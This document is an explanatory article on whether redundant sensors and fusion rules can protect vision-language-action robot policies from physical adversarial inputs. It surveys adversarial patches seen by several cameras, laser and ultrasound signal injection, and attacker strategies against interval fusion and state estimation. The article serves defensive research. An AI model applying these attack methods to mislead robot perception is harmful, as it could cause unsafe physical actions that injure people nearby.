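# Can redundant sensing protect vision-language-action robots from physical adversarial inputs?

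## Vision-language-action robots, physical attacks and redundant sensors

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and outputs movements. It is a type of policy, which is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does, and developers train it mostly on recorded demonstrations of tasks. Cameras supply nearly all of the model's information about the robot's surroundings, so a person who can change what the cameras record can change how the robot moves. A physical adversarial input is a change to the scene, or a signal aimed at a sensor, that is made to cause a wrong action without altering the software.

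Engineers have long used more sensors than a task needs, so that a system can detect a bad reading or override it with good ones. Control theorists have proved that this works when few enough sensors are corrupt. Many VLA robots already carry several sensors, but they usually lack a stated rule for comparing them, and it is unclear how much protection the extra sensors give without one.

### One control cycle

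The model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example because its developers published its timing. Each query to the model contains two or three camera images, a language command and a list of joint angles (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). In a typical set-up, one image comes from a scene camera with a fixed view of the workspace and another from a wrist camera on the arm. The joint angles are proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body. The model returns an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, which for π0 is 50 time steps long.

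The robot executes only part of each chunk before the system captures new images and computes another. Arms that take 20 commands a second execute 16 steps, and robots that take 50 a second execute 25, so queries are 0.8 or 0.5 seconds apart. Between queries, the arm moves open-loop, meaning that new images cannot alter its movement, so one corrupted image can control half a second of motion or more. This interval is longer than computation requires, since a query with three images takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

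Newer policies use the same cycle. The policy in *RoboQuest* (2026) receives three camera views, the joint state and an instruction, and predicts 20 steps, or one second, of motion.

### The recurring models and the LIBERO test

Four open models turn up again and again in research on attacks and defences.

| Model | Input at each query | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | one scene image, instruction | one action of seven numbers |
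| OpenVLA-OFT | scene image, wrist image, joint readings, instruction | chunk of 8 actions on LIBERO |
| π0 | two or three images, joint angles, instruction | chunk of 50 actions |
| π0.5 | images from all cameras, joint and base readings, instruction | a subtask in words, then a chunk |

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a network of 7 billion parameters, built on the language model Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 robot episodes. The network outputs seven numbers that set the gripper's change of position, its change of orientation, and whether it opens or closes. Because it receives one camera image and no joint readings, it has no second sensor reading to compare with the image in the same query. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a faster, retrained version that also receives a wrist image and joint readings. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues,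 2025) describes a successor to π0 built to work in unfamiliar homes. The model first produces a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then computes movements from that subtask and the sensor readings.

Researchers usually compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks to study lifelong learning, or how a robot learns new tasks without losing old ones. VLA tests mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the positions of the objects, Object varies which object the robot must move, Goal varies the goal but keeps the scene the same, and Long uses tasks with several steps. An episode succeeds when all its listed conditions are true, such as the bowl being on the plate. The score is the share of episodes that succeed.

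This makes LIBERO a fairly coarse measure of safety. When Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked a real arm in *Phantom Menace*, it dropped objects, collided with things, grasped the wrong object and moved erratically. A LIBERO score would count all of these as the same failure.

It is also hard to tell from a high score how a policy uses its spare sensors. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average from 76.5% to 97.1%, but their version with only the scene camera reached 95.3%. The wrist camera and joint readings together added less than two points on average (nearly four on Long). A policy could score that well while relying almost entirely on one camera, and a test using inputs that haven't been tampered with would not expose this.

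### Changing the scene or injecting a signal

The simplest physical attack does not tamper with the sensors. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker uses a printed sheet 18 centimetres square, mounted in a real robot's workspace and roughly facing the overhead camera. The sheet is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed image region designed to mislead a vision model. The camera works correctly throughout and accurately records the scene, including the patch. Any other camera facing that spot may record the patch too.

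In a signal injection attack, the attacker sends light, sound, radio or other energy into a sensor so that it reports something false. Lu and colleagues studied lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound aimed at a VLA robot's cameras and microphone, and they point out that an attacker can switch these signals on and off, unlike a printed patch. The weakness is in the transducer, which turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal but, as *Sensor Security* (2022) explains, cannot distinguish legitimate inputs from malicious ones. Encryption does not help much, because cryptographic protocols can protect the communication while the sensor itself remains open to attack, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

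*Sensor Security* uses a pressure gauge to distinguish the two cases. An attacker can change the pressure of the room, which the gauge then reads correctly, or drive the gauge's diaphragm directly, which produces a false reading without changing the room's pressure. A second gauge on the far wall would expose the false reading, but if the attacker had changed the room's pressure, both gauges would agree.

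Lu and colleagues use "light projection" for both patterns projected onto the surroundings, which reach the camera by reflection, and patterns projected directly onto the lens. These attacks differ for a robot with two cameras, because a pattern on the table can enter both views, while light on one lens corrupts only that camera's view.

### Three kinds of redundancy

Redundancy is easiest to picture as duplication, such as three rangefinders measuring the distance to the same wall. If one drifts or is attacked, its reading differs from the other two. Nothing in the table above is quite like this. The scene camera and the wrist camera view the task from different places, so each may show things the other misses.

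More often, a VLA robot has different sensors whose readings are physically linked. The joint angles determine where the wrist camera is, so they constrain how its image should shift as the arm moves. They also constrain where the gripper should appear in the scene image. If the readings are inconsistent, something is wrong, but the inconsistency alone does not identify the faulty sensor. This check is also limited to what both sensors carry information about, and joint angles carry none about where a cup stands before the arm touches it.

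The remaining kind of redundancy is repeated readings over time. If a policy computes a new chunk of actions before the old one runs out, several chunks contain a prediction for the same instant, and a program can combine them. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) proposes a way to do this that assumes at most a fixed number of the overlapping predictions are untrustworthy. Momentary glare or a dropped frame can fit that assumption. Without correction, blank images at two of every seven queries cut success on one task from 100% to 51%. But a patch that lies on the table for the whole episode can corrupt every prediction in the overlap. A policy also may not use this redundancy. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks in π0, found that it hurt performance, and dropped it.

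### When two cameras fail together

Extra sensors help most when their failures are independent. Suppose an attack fools each of two cameras one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail together one time in a hundred. If a single object fools both, they may fail together nearly one time in ten, and the second camera adds almost no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several sensors or models wrong at the same time.

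Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, simulated this situation. They placed a patch 25 centimetres square beneath an object that the robot had to handle, and computed how it would appear from the scene camera and the wrist camera, accounting for perspective and for nearer objects that hid parts of it. Both cameras work correctly and show the same patch on the same table, so a check for disagreement between their images would not detect the attack. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) instead corrupted the two inputs with a separate patch for each camera, on the ground that aligning one patch across both views in real time was not feasible.

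The difference matters for any guarantee that assumes a limit on the attacker, called an attack budget. If the budget is one corrupt camera, a single sheet of paper in view of both cameras can exceed it.

Sensors can also fail together because of how their data is processed. OpenVLA-OFT passes the images from both cameras through the same vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, so a pattern that misleads the encoder in one view could plausibly mislead it in the other. Ordinary faults can also affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that methods for combining sensors often assume independent failures. This assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring distance. It can be wrong when a software fault freezes or delays data before it is combined, or when a calibration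 fault misaligns the sensors while each one still appears healthy.

### Fusion as a stated step, and fusion inside a network

Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate or decision. Much of the evidence on attacking it comes from self-driving cars, whose software traditionally consists of separate modules. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers about sensor attacks, describes the standard order as perception and localization, then prediction, planning and control. The modules pass along state estimates, which are explicit figures or ranges for quantities such as position, speed or the distance to an obstacle.

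An investigator can trace an error through such a stack. In one of the survey's examples, false laser returns create a phantom moving vehicle, the tracker keeps it from frame to frame, the prediction module extends its path into the car's own lane, and the planner brakes. The survey treats fusion as a separate step, which a false reading passes only if it dominates the combined estimate. An engineer can inspect that step, test it alone, or replace it with a stricter rule.

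Robotics has been moving away from this design. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from modular pipelines with hand-engineered controllers to end-to-end policies, which developers train as one network from sensor input to action. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, converts each camera image into 256 lists of numbers and the joint readings into one more. It joins these to the instruction in a single sequence and computes the movements from the whole sequence. Training adjusts the network to match demonstrated movements. The design doesn't require an explicit estimate of the cup's position, and no code limits the wrist camera's weight. In this approach, called learned fusion, training determines how much weight each input gets.

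That weighting can be lopsided. In tests on a two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues watched another VLA model, RDT-1B, miss a bowl and keep pouring ingredients into empty space. They suspected that it relied too much on joint readings and too little on the cameras. The written subtask in π0.5 doesn't restore a state estimate either. A person can read "pick up the plate", but the phrase gives no location, and the model derives the phrase from the same images that an attacker may have corrupted.

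Results from modular systems therefore do not automatically transfer. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their survey. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

### What to ask of each case

The evidence on whether redundant sensing can protect a vision-language-action (VLA) robot from physical adversarial inputs comes from theorems about abstract sensors, attacks on cars and tests on robot arms. These can be compared by their assumptions but not by their success rates, so it helps to ask the same three questions about every case.

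1. **What may the attacker corrupt?** The answer might be one sensor of the attacker's choice, any minority of the sensors, a region of an image up to a certain size, or an object that every camera can record. A defence against one of these may be worthless against another.

2. **Are the failures independent?** Counting sensors is not enough. Two cameras facing one patch can fail as one, while a camera and a joint sensor have little in common for a printed pattern to exploit.

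3. **What rule limits the influence of one sensor?** Suppose that three rangefinders report 1.00, 1.02 and 9.00 metres, and the last is false. Their average is 3.67 metres, and the attacker can push it as far as the false reading will go. Their median is 1.02 metres, and no value of the third reading can move it outside the range of the two honest ones. The sensors are the same in both calculations; the protection comes from the rule. A trained policy may behave more like the average or more like the median, and its list of inputs does not settle which.

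## Interval fusion: a guarantee when a minority of sensors is wrong

The median of three rangefinder readings withstands one false reading, but it doesn't show how far it may be from the true distance, which a robot needs to know to stop short of a wall. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, therefore had each sensor report an interval, with a lower and an upper limit for the quantity it measures. A rangefinder that reads 10.0 metres with an error of at most 0.4 metres reports [9.6, 10.4]. A reading is correct if its interval contains the true value, even if the interval is very wide and therefore vague.

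### Marzullo's rule

The rule takes n intervals and a number f, the maximum number of sensors the designer thinks could be wrong at once. It outputs the interval between the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f of the n intervals.

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a wall that is 10.0 metres away, and an attacker controls sensor D.

| Sensor | Reported interval (metres) | Contains 10.0? |
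|---|---|---|
| A | [9.6, 10.4] | yes |
| B | [9.8, 10.6] | yes |
| C | [9.5, 10.3] | yes |
| D | [10.3, 11.1] | no |

With f = 1, a point must lie in at least three of the four intervals. The lowest such point is 9.8, where B's interval begins inside those of A and C. The highest is 10.4, where A's interval ends. The output is [9.8, 10.4], which contains the true distance and is 0.6 metres wide, narrower than any of the four intervals.

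The output contains the true value if every honest sensor's interval contains it and no more than f of the n sensors are faulty. At least n − f intervals then contain the true value, and the output covers every point that lies in that many intervals. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, verified this with a computer proof checker, using those two conditions as his axioms about the sensors. The argument doesn't need an honest majority, but without one the output may be too wide to use.

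Without D, the three honest intervals overlap in [9.8, 10.3], so D's false reading moved the upper end by 0.1 metres. Whatever D reports, the output stays within [9.6, 10.4], because each end must lie in three intervals and D can supply only one of them, so at least two honest intervals must contain each end. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) uses the general version of this limit, in which at least n − 2f honest intervals must contain each end. A wildly false reading has the least effect. If D reports [50.0, 50.8], it overlaps none of the other intervals and the output shrinks to [9.8, 10.3].

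A plain average has no such limit. The midpoints of the original four readings average 10.2 metres, but moving D to [50.0, 50.8] raises the average to about 20.1. A change of x in one of n readings moves the average by x/n, and Ao and colleagues point out that an attacker can make x arbitrarily large. If more honest sensors are added, the attacker can still move the average just as far by reporting a larger error.

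### How wide the output can be

An interval from zero to a kilometre would contain the distance to the wall but be useless for deciding when to stop. Marzullo's other results limit the width of the fused interval, and they depend on how f compares with n.

| Sensors that may be wrong | Limit on the output's width | Fewest sensors if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f < n/3 | no wider than some honest sensor's interval | 4 |
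| n/3 ≤ f < n/2 | no wider than some sensor's interval, perhaps a corrupt one's | 3 |
| f ≥ n/2 | none | 2 |

Both thresholds come from counting. At least n − f intervals contain the left end of the output, and at least n − f contain the right end. Since there are only n intervals, at least n − 2f of them contain both ends, and the output cannot be wider than any of those. If f is below n/2, there is at least one such interval. If f is below n/3, there are more than f of them, so at least one comes from an uncorrupted sensor.

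Marzullo's printed theorem for f below n/3 states that the output is no wider than the (f + 1)th narrowest honest interval. Rushby repeats this bound, as do Ao and colleagues, but it fails on a small example. If the true distance is 10 metres and four honest sensors read [9, 10], [10, 11], [9, 11] and [5, 15], then with f = 1 the output is [9, 11]. That is 2 metres wide, but the second-narrowest reading is only 1 metre wide. The counting argument supports only the weaker statement in the table.

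When f is between n/3 and n/2, Rushby finds the limit on the output's width unhelpful, because a corrupt sensor's interval may be arbitrarily wide. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) later proved, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, that whenever f is below n/2, the output is no wider than the combined widths of the two widest correct intervals. This holds because each end of the output lies in at least one correct interval, and every correct interval contains the true value. Three sensors with one corrupt therefore still give a usable answer, though a less precise one than four would.

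No fusion rule can extend the guarantee to cases where half or more of the sensors are under attack. In *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles under Sensor Attacks*, Yang and Lv (2021) considered a car with several sensors that measure the gap to the vehicle in front. They proved that the gap can be recovered if and only if fewer than half the sensors are under attack. Once half are, the attacker can choose false readings that make a different gap fit the data equally well.

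Marzullo's output can also jump when a reading changes slightly. If D's lower limit rises from 10.40 to 10.41 in the example, D no longer overlaps A, and the upper end of the output drops from 10.4 to 10.3, so a one-centimetre shift in the false reading moves that end by ten centimetres. Rushby warns that a controller could pass such a jump on to the motors as a "thump". He prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (f + 1)th largest lower limit and the (f + 1)th smallest upper limit. It gives [9.8, 10.4] before and after the shift. Its interval also contains the true value and has the same worst-case width, though it can be slightly wider in ordinary cases.

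### When more sensors are corrupt than the rule allows

Suppose the attacker also takes over sensor C and makes it report [10.5, 11.3], while the program still assumes f = 1. Three intervals overlap between 10.3 and 10.4 (A, B and D) and again between 10.5 and 10.6 (B, C and D). The output is [10.3, 10.6], which excludes the true distance of 10.0.

This output is half as wide as the correct one, so it looks like a better measurement. Marzullo's test for faulty sensors flags any interval that does not touch the output, but here all four touch it, so the test flags none. If the robot had to stop whenever any point in the output was below 10.2 metres, it would stop for [9.8, 10.4] and keep moving for [10.3, 10.6], although the wall is equally close in both cases.

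With f = 2, the output would be [9.8, 11.1], which contains the true distance again but is wider than any single reading. The attacker could stretch it much further. If C and D both reported [50.0, 50.8], the output would run from 9.8 to 50.8 metres. The robot would stop, but it would also stop if the wall were safely far away. A larger f therefore reduces the risk of missing a danger but increases the risk of false alarms. Ivanov and colleagues suggest setting f to the largest whole number below n/2, which is 1 for four sensors.

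### Several computers that must agree

The condition f < n/3 resembles a rule about agreement among processors with Byzantine faults. A component with such a fault may do anything, including what an informed attacker would choose. Processors that exchange messages can agree on a common value only if fewer than a third of them are faulty (n ≥ 3f + 1), because a faulty processor can send different values to different recipients. With three processors, one that receives conflicting accounts from the other two cannot tell which of them is faulty.

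A single computer that reads all the sensors does not have this problem. In *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, Kosut and Tong analysed a fusion centre that polls sensors for a message they are all supposed to know. If fewer than half the sensors are corrupt, they do not reduce the rate at which the centre can reliably receive the message. Once half are corrupt, they can behave exactly like honest sensors with a different message, so the centre can do no better than guess.

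One third appears in the two results for different reasons. In the agreement problem, a faulty processor can send inconsistent messages, while in Marzullo's width limit, a corrupt sensor can report an interval of any width. Marzullo does not address agreement, but he notes that a control program running in several copies would need an agreement protocol to distribute the sensor values. A robot with one control computer can therefore use the threshold of one half, but a robot with duplicate controllers may also need the stricter 3f + 1 if a faulty component can give each controller a different value.

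*Robust distributed computing and sensing algorithm* (Brooks and Iyengar, 1996) presents a method for several computers that each collect the readings. As Ao and colleagues describe it, each computer splits the number line into regions according to how many intervals cover them, and discards the regions that fewer than n − f intervals cover. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that cover its region.

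Their example has five sensors, one of them faulty. The readings are [0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5] and [2.7, 6.7]. At least four intervals overlap in three regions: [1.5, 2.7] with four, [2.7, 2.8] with five and [2.8, 3.2] with four. The midpoints of these regions are 2.1, 2.75 and 3.0, and their average, weighted by the number of overlapping intervals, is about 2.63. The computer outputs this average and the interval [1.5, 3.2], which is the same interval Marzullo's rule would give.

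The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm adds a single best estimate to Marzullo's rule, which is useful for a controller that needs one number. It also brings closer agreement when a faulty sensor sends different readings to different computers. For five sensors with one faulty, the largest possible disagreement is about 31% smaller than under Marzullo's rule, according to the formula of Ao and colleagues. This comparison slightly favors Brooks–Iyengar, because it measures the gap between two points for that algorithm but between the far ends of two intervals for Marzullo's rule. The advantage also fades in large networks where a third of the sensors are faulty.

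None of this improves the guarantee about the truth. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar, 2022) showed that agreement can even work against accuracy, since computers that all output the same constant agree perfectly but measure nothing. Researchers still build on Brooks–Iyengar fusion. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (Iyer and Iyengar, 2026) reports simulations of networks with a fifth of the sensors faulty, in which plain averaging degraded severely while Brooks–Iyengar fusion came close to the theoretical limit.

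### What an attacker can do within the limit

If fewer than half the sensors are corrupt and f is set correctly, the fused interval always contains the true value, but an attacker can still widen it. Ivanov and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the fusion rule and tries to widen the interval so that a vehicle concludes it may be in an unsafe state. The attacker escapes detection only if each false interval touches the fused interval and has its usual width, because the system knows how precise each sensor should be.

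The sensors in this model take turns transmitting on a shared line, so an attacker who controls a late sensor can choose its interval after seeing the others. The worst case also depends on which sensors are corrupt. Corrupting the least precise ones makes it no worse than with no attack, because their wide intervals could have fallen in the same places anyway. An attacker who corrupts the most precise sensors can produce the widest output possible for that number of corrupt sensors, so Ivanov and colleagues conclude that designers should protect those sensors first.

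They also recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first, so that an attacker who controls one has to commit to an interval early. They found examples where the reverse order works better, but on average the recommended order never gave a wider output in any configuration they computed. In one configuration with five sensors, two of them corrupt, four intervals were 5 units wide and one was 20. The expected output was 6.7 units wide with the most precise sensors first and 10.3 with the least precise first. With one corrupt sensor, the widths were almost the same, at 6.13 and 6.15 respectively.

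The vehicle tests used the LandShark, an unmanned ground robot that can estimate its speed from two wheel encoders, GPS and a camera. At 10 miles per hour, the intervals were 0.2 miles per hour wide for an encoder, 1 for GPS and 2 for the camera. In a simulated convoy with one corrupt sensor per vehicle, an alarm sounded if the fused interval reached 9.5 or 10.5 miles per hour. When the least precise sensors reported first, the attack caused false alarms for high speed in 15.3% of runs and for low speed in 16.8%. With a random order, each type of false alarm occurred in a little over 5% of runs, and with the recommended order, neither occurred. Carrying past readings forward with a model of the vehicle's motion reduced the false alarms in the first two orders.

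On the real robot, the researchers used GPS and the two encoders, drove in a straight line and corrupted the right encoder, which transmitted second. The fused speed interval averaged 0.40 metres per second wide when the most precise sensor transmitted first and 0.65 when the least precise did. This is good evidence that changing only the transmission order limits the attacker's influence on the estimate. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the test measured the interval's width and not how the vehicle responded.

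### The three premises

All the sensors must report the same quantity at the same moment, but they can be different kinds of device. Marzullo notes that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer if the gas law relates the pressure to the temperature. The interval must also account for delays. If a reading is 0.1 seconds old and the object can move at 1 metre per second, the interval needs another 0.1 metres on each side. To apply the rule to a robot's scene and wrist cameras, an engineer would have to derive the position of an object, such as a cup, from each image separately, with a limit on the error. An end-to-end policy does not necessarily produce such intervals.

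Even sensors that report the same quantity may be too imprecise to help. In Marzullo's example, a detector far along a train track can report only that the train has not yet arrived. This reading is correct but barely narrows down the train's position, and fusing many such readings gives a poor result.

Interval fusion also requires known error limits for sensors that are not under attack. For the LandShark's encoders, the limits came from the manufacturer, but for GPS and the camera, the researchers drove the robot in the open and recorded the largest error they saw. A larger error somewhere else would make an unattacked sensor count toward f. Park, Ivanov and colleagues allow for this by giving each sensor a model of its temporary faults, and they look for attacks in readings that contradict each other more than those models permit.

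Yang and Lv's method combines sensor readings without known error limits. If up to q of N sensors may be corrupt, it examines every group of N − q sensors, picks the group whose readings lie closest to their own average, and outputs that average. The output's error is at most three times the largest error of any uncorrupted sensor, whatever the attacker does. But a designer who doesn't know that largest error cannot state this bound in metres, and the method still needs known limits to identify which sensors are under attack.

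Finally, no more than f sensors can be corrupt. Yang and Lv justify this assumption by physical limits, such as a laser beam too narrow to hit more than one camera at a time. Their result holds even if the attacker switches targets from one moment to the next. Marzullo's rule can also handle switching, but only if the program reads all the sensors within a period in which no more than f of them fail. Neither method helps against a printed patch that two cameras can see, because it counts as two corrupt sensors.

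If no point lies in n − f intervals, more than f sensors must be wrong, and the robot can stop. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the false intervals close enough to overlap the correct ones, as happened with C and D in the example.

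## State estimation under attack: how many sensors are enough

Interval fusion needs several sensors that measure the same quantity, but many robots have few duplicates. A cart may have one sensor for its position and another for its velocity. The program can still check these against each other if it has a model of how the cart moves. If the velocity sensor reads 1 metre per second, the cart's position should change by 10 centimetres every tenth of a second, so an unchanging position reading contradicts the velocity reading.

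Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) laid the foundations for this approach in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They worked out when a program can recover a system's true state exactly even though an attacker controls some of its sensors.

### The model of motion and the attacker

The state is the list of numbers needed to predict what the system does next, such as a cart's position and velocity. Two equations describe how it changes and what the sensors report:

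x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and the matrix A turns it into the state one step later. The list y(t) has one reading from each of the p sensors. The matrix C turns the state into the readings the sensors would produce without an attack, and a(t) is what the attacker adds to them. Its entries are zero for unattacked sensors and can be any number for the attacked ones, of which there are at most s. The equations omit the motor commands because these are known and their effect can be subtracted.

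The program is given A and C but not which sensors the attacker controls. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which Fawzi and colleagues consider realistic when taking over a sensor takes longer than estimating the state. The attacker can still switch the false signals from those sensors on and off.

A system is observable if uncorrupted readings over a period of time determine its state. A position sensor alone makes the cart observable, because two successive positions also reveal its velocity. A velocity sensor alone isn't enough, because carts that start at 2 metres and 7 metres give the same readings forever if they move at the same velocity.

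### Why the system must survive the loss of 2s sensors

The central theorem is that a program can recover the state exactly, whatever the attacker does to s sensors, if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Fawzi and colleagues proved an equivalent condition. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, stated the condition in the form given here and called it 2s-sparse observability.

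If the s attacked sensors were known, the program could ignore them and would only need to determine the state from the rest. Because they are unknown, the state must still be determinable after any 2s sensors are removed. Suppose that without some group of 2s sensors, the remaining ones cannot distinguish state X from state Y. Split the group into two halves, G and H, with s sensors each. If the true state is X, an attacker who controls H can make it report what it would report in state Y. If the true state is Y, an attacker who controls G can make it report what it would report in state X. In both cases, G's readings fit X, H's readings fit Y, and the rest fit both. The program therefore receives the same data, and no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

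Conversely, if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, only one state can explain the readings with at most s corrupt sensors. Suppose two different states could both do so. Between them, the two explanations would involve at most 2s corrupt sensors. The remaining sensors would be uncorrupted in both explanations, so they would have to give the same readings in both states. The system would then be unobservable from those sensors alone, which contradicts the assumption.

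Once s reaches half of p, removing 2s sensors leaves none, so the limit of one half from interval fusion applies here too. The most attacks that p sensors can tolerate is therefore the largest whole number below p/2. Taking more successive readings than the state has entries does not raise the number of attacks the program can tolerate.

The limit applies to control as well as estimation. Fawzi and colleagues showed that if a rule that computes commands from past readings can bring the system to its target quickly enough despite attacks on any q sensors, then the state must also be recoverable under those attacks. The rule could be a neural network, so end-to-end training does not avoid the limit, at least for systems that obey these linear equations.

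### Three position sensors or two

Suppose the cart moves along a rail at constant velocity and one of its four sensors may be corrupt, so s = 1. The program must be able to compute both position and velocity with any two sensors removed.

| Sensors | Worst pair to lose | What remains | Tolerates one corrupt sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 position, 1 velocity | two position | one position, one velocity | yes |
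| 2 position, 2 velocity | both position | two velocity | no |

With two of each, let the first position sensor read 2, 3 and 4 metres at successive seconds while the second reads 7, 8 and 9. Both velocity sensors read 1 metre per second. Each position sensor describes a cart moving at exactly that speed, so one of them must be wrong by 5 metres, but nothing in the data shows which. A third position sensor would settle it. (Three position sensors with no velocity sensor would also be enough.)

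The velocity sensors restrict what the attacker can report. If the second position sensor read 2, 3.5 and 5 metres, it would imply a speed of 1.5 metres per second, which contradicts the other three sensors, so the program could identify it as corrupt. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the error constant from the first reading, because a sudden jump would also contradict the model.

Both arrangements have four sensors, so counting sensors is not enough. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of A and C reach the maximum, so randomly chosen matrices would practically never fall short. But the matrices of engineered systems are not random. The cart's velocity, for example, does not depend on its position, so the matrix has an exact zero where a random matrix almost never would.

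Their simulation of a power grid is an exception of this kind. It had 35 sensors, enough to tolerate 17 corrupt ones if only the number mattered. But only one sensor measured a generator's rotor angle directly, and without it the state was unobservable. If an attacker could choose which sensor to corrupt, the grid could not tolerate even one, so the researchers had to exempt the rotor-angle sensor from attack in their tests.

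Changing how the system moves can sometimes fix this. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a local controller with protected access to the true state can be tuned to raise the number of tolerable attacks to the maximum, provided its commands can influence the whole state. If such a controller pulled the cart towards a home position, the cart's acceleration would depend on its position. The velocity readings would then contain information about position, and two sensors of each kind would be enough.

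### When part of the state is enough

Even without a protected controller, the readings from the cart with two sensors of each kind narrow its starting position to two possibilities, 2 and 7 metres. More generally, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that if a system stays observable after the removal of any s sensors, the number of plausible states is finite. A controller could then look for a command that is safe in all of them.

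The cart's speed is also certain, since both explanations agree on it. A program that only had to enforce a speed limit would not need to know which position was right. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a version of the theorem in which the sensors left after any removal need only determine the quantities that matter for safety. In a model of a mobile phone network, the number of tolerable attacks rose from one to two when safety meant avoiding an outage in each cell, and to three when it depended on the total load.

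Al-Eryani also found that these numbers can be fragile when engineers estimate the model from data. A model error of a fraction of a per cent changed the calculated number of tolerable attacks by a factor of three. Observability is a yes-or-no property, and a system can pass the test so narrowly that small errors make the result useless. A designer therefore also needs to know the margin by which the system passes.

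### What survives noise

The theorem on exact recovery assumes that uncompromised sensors make no errors. Real sensors disagree slightly, so an attacker can hide a small false signal among their ordinary errors. The program can then no longer recover the state exactly, but it can still limit the error in its estimate.

Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, assumed that every honest sensor's noise stays below a known limit. Their program fits one state to all the readings and raises an alarm if any reading lies too far from the fit. If there is no alarm, the estimate is wrong by at most a fixed multiple of the noise limit, even with up to q corrupt sensors. The multiple is

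(√p + 1)√(p − q) / ρ

where ρ measures how well the least informative group of p − q sensors determines the state. For three position sensors accurate to 1 centimetre, one of them possibly corrupt, ρ is √2 and the estimate is wrong by at most about 2.7 centimetres. As ρ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, which is the trouble with a system that only just passes the observability test.

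Noise with a normal distribution has no fixed maximum, so a single large error doesn't prove that a sensor is under attack. For such noise, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, proposed checking whether sensor readings are consistent over a long period. Their program runs a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine a model's predictions with new readings, on every group of p − s sensors. It accepts a group if its readings stay close enough to the group's own estimate.

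The accepted group may still include corrupt sensors, but it must also include an honest one, which limits how far the estimate can drift. If the 2s condition holds, the average squared error over a long period is, with high probability, at most slightly higher than that of the least informative group of p − s honest sensors. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker can make the s most useful sensors report zero, leaving only the others.

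### The cost of finding the corrupt sensors

With four sensors and one possibly corrupt, there are four groups of three to check, but with 20 sensors and five possibly corrupt, there are 15,504 groups of 15. Finding the smallest set of corrupt sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Fawzi and colleagues replaced this search with an easier problem, minimising the total size of the estimated sensor errors instead of the number of sensors with errors. Computers can solve this version efficiently, but the answer is not always right. On a randomly generated system with 20 sensors, the method recovered every tested state with up to five corrupt sensors, while the theoretical maximum is nine. The attacks in this test were random, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who chooses the worst sensors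 and signals.

Other methods keep the original problem but search it more efficiently. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic solver to select a set of components to treat as uncompromised and a second program to test whether the readings fit that selection. When they don't, the second program looks for a small set of components that cannot all be uncompromised, so the solver can rule out many selections at once. Lee and colleagues save memory by running one partial estimator for each sensor instead of one for each group. Shoukry and Tabuada's method reduced computing time about tenfold in simulations.

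A robot arm with two cameras and a set of joint sensors has few groups to search if the joint sensors count as one source, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to applying the theorem.

### Attacks on the motors

An attacker may also change the commands that reach the motors. The program then does not know what the motors did, so it can no longer subtract the effect of the commands. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues proved a matching theorem for up to r attacked actuators and s attacked sensors. The state can be recovered, possibly after a delay, if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2s of them can determine it, even when any 2r actuator inputs are unknown.

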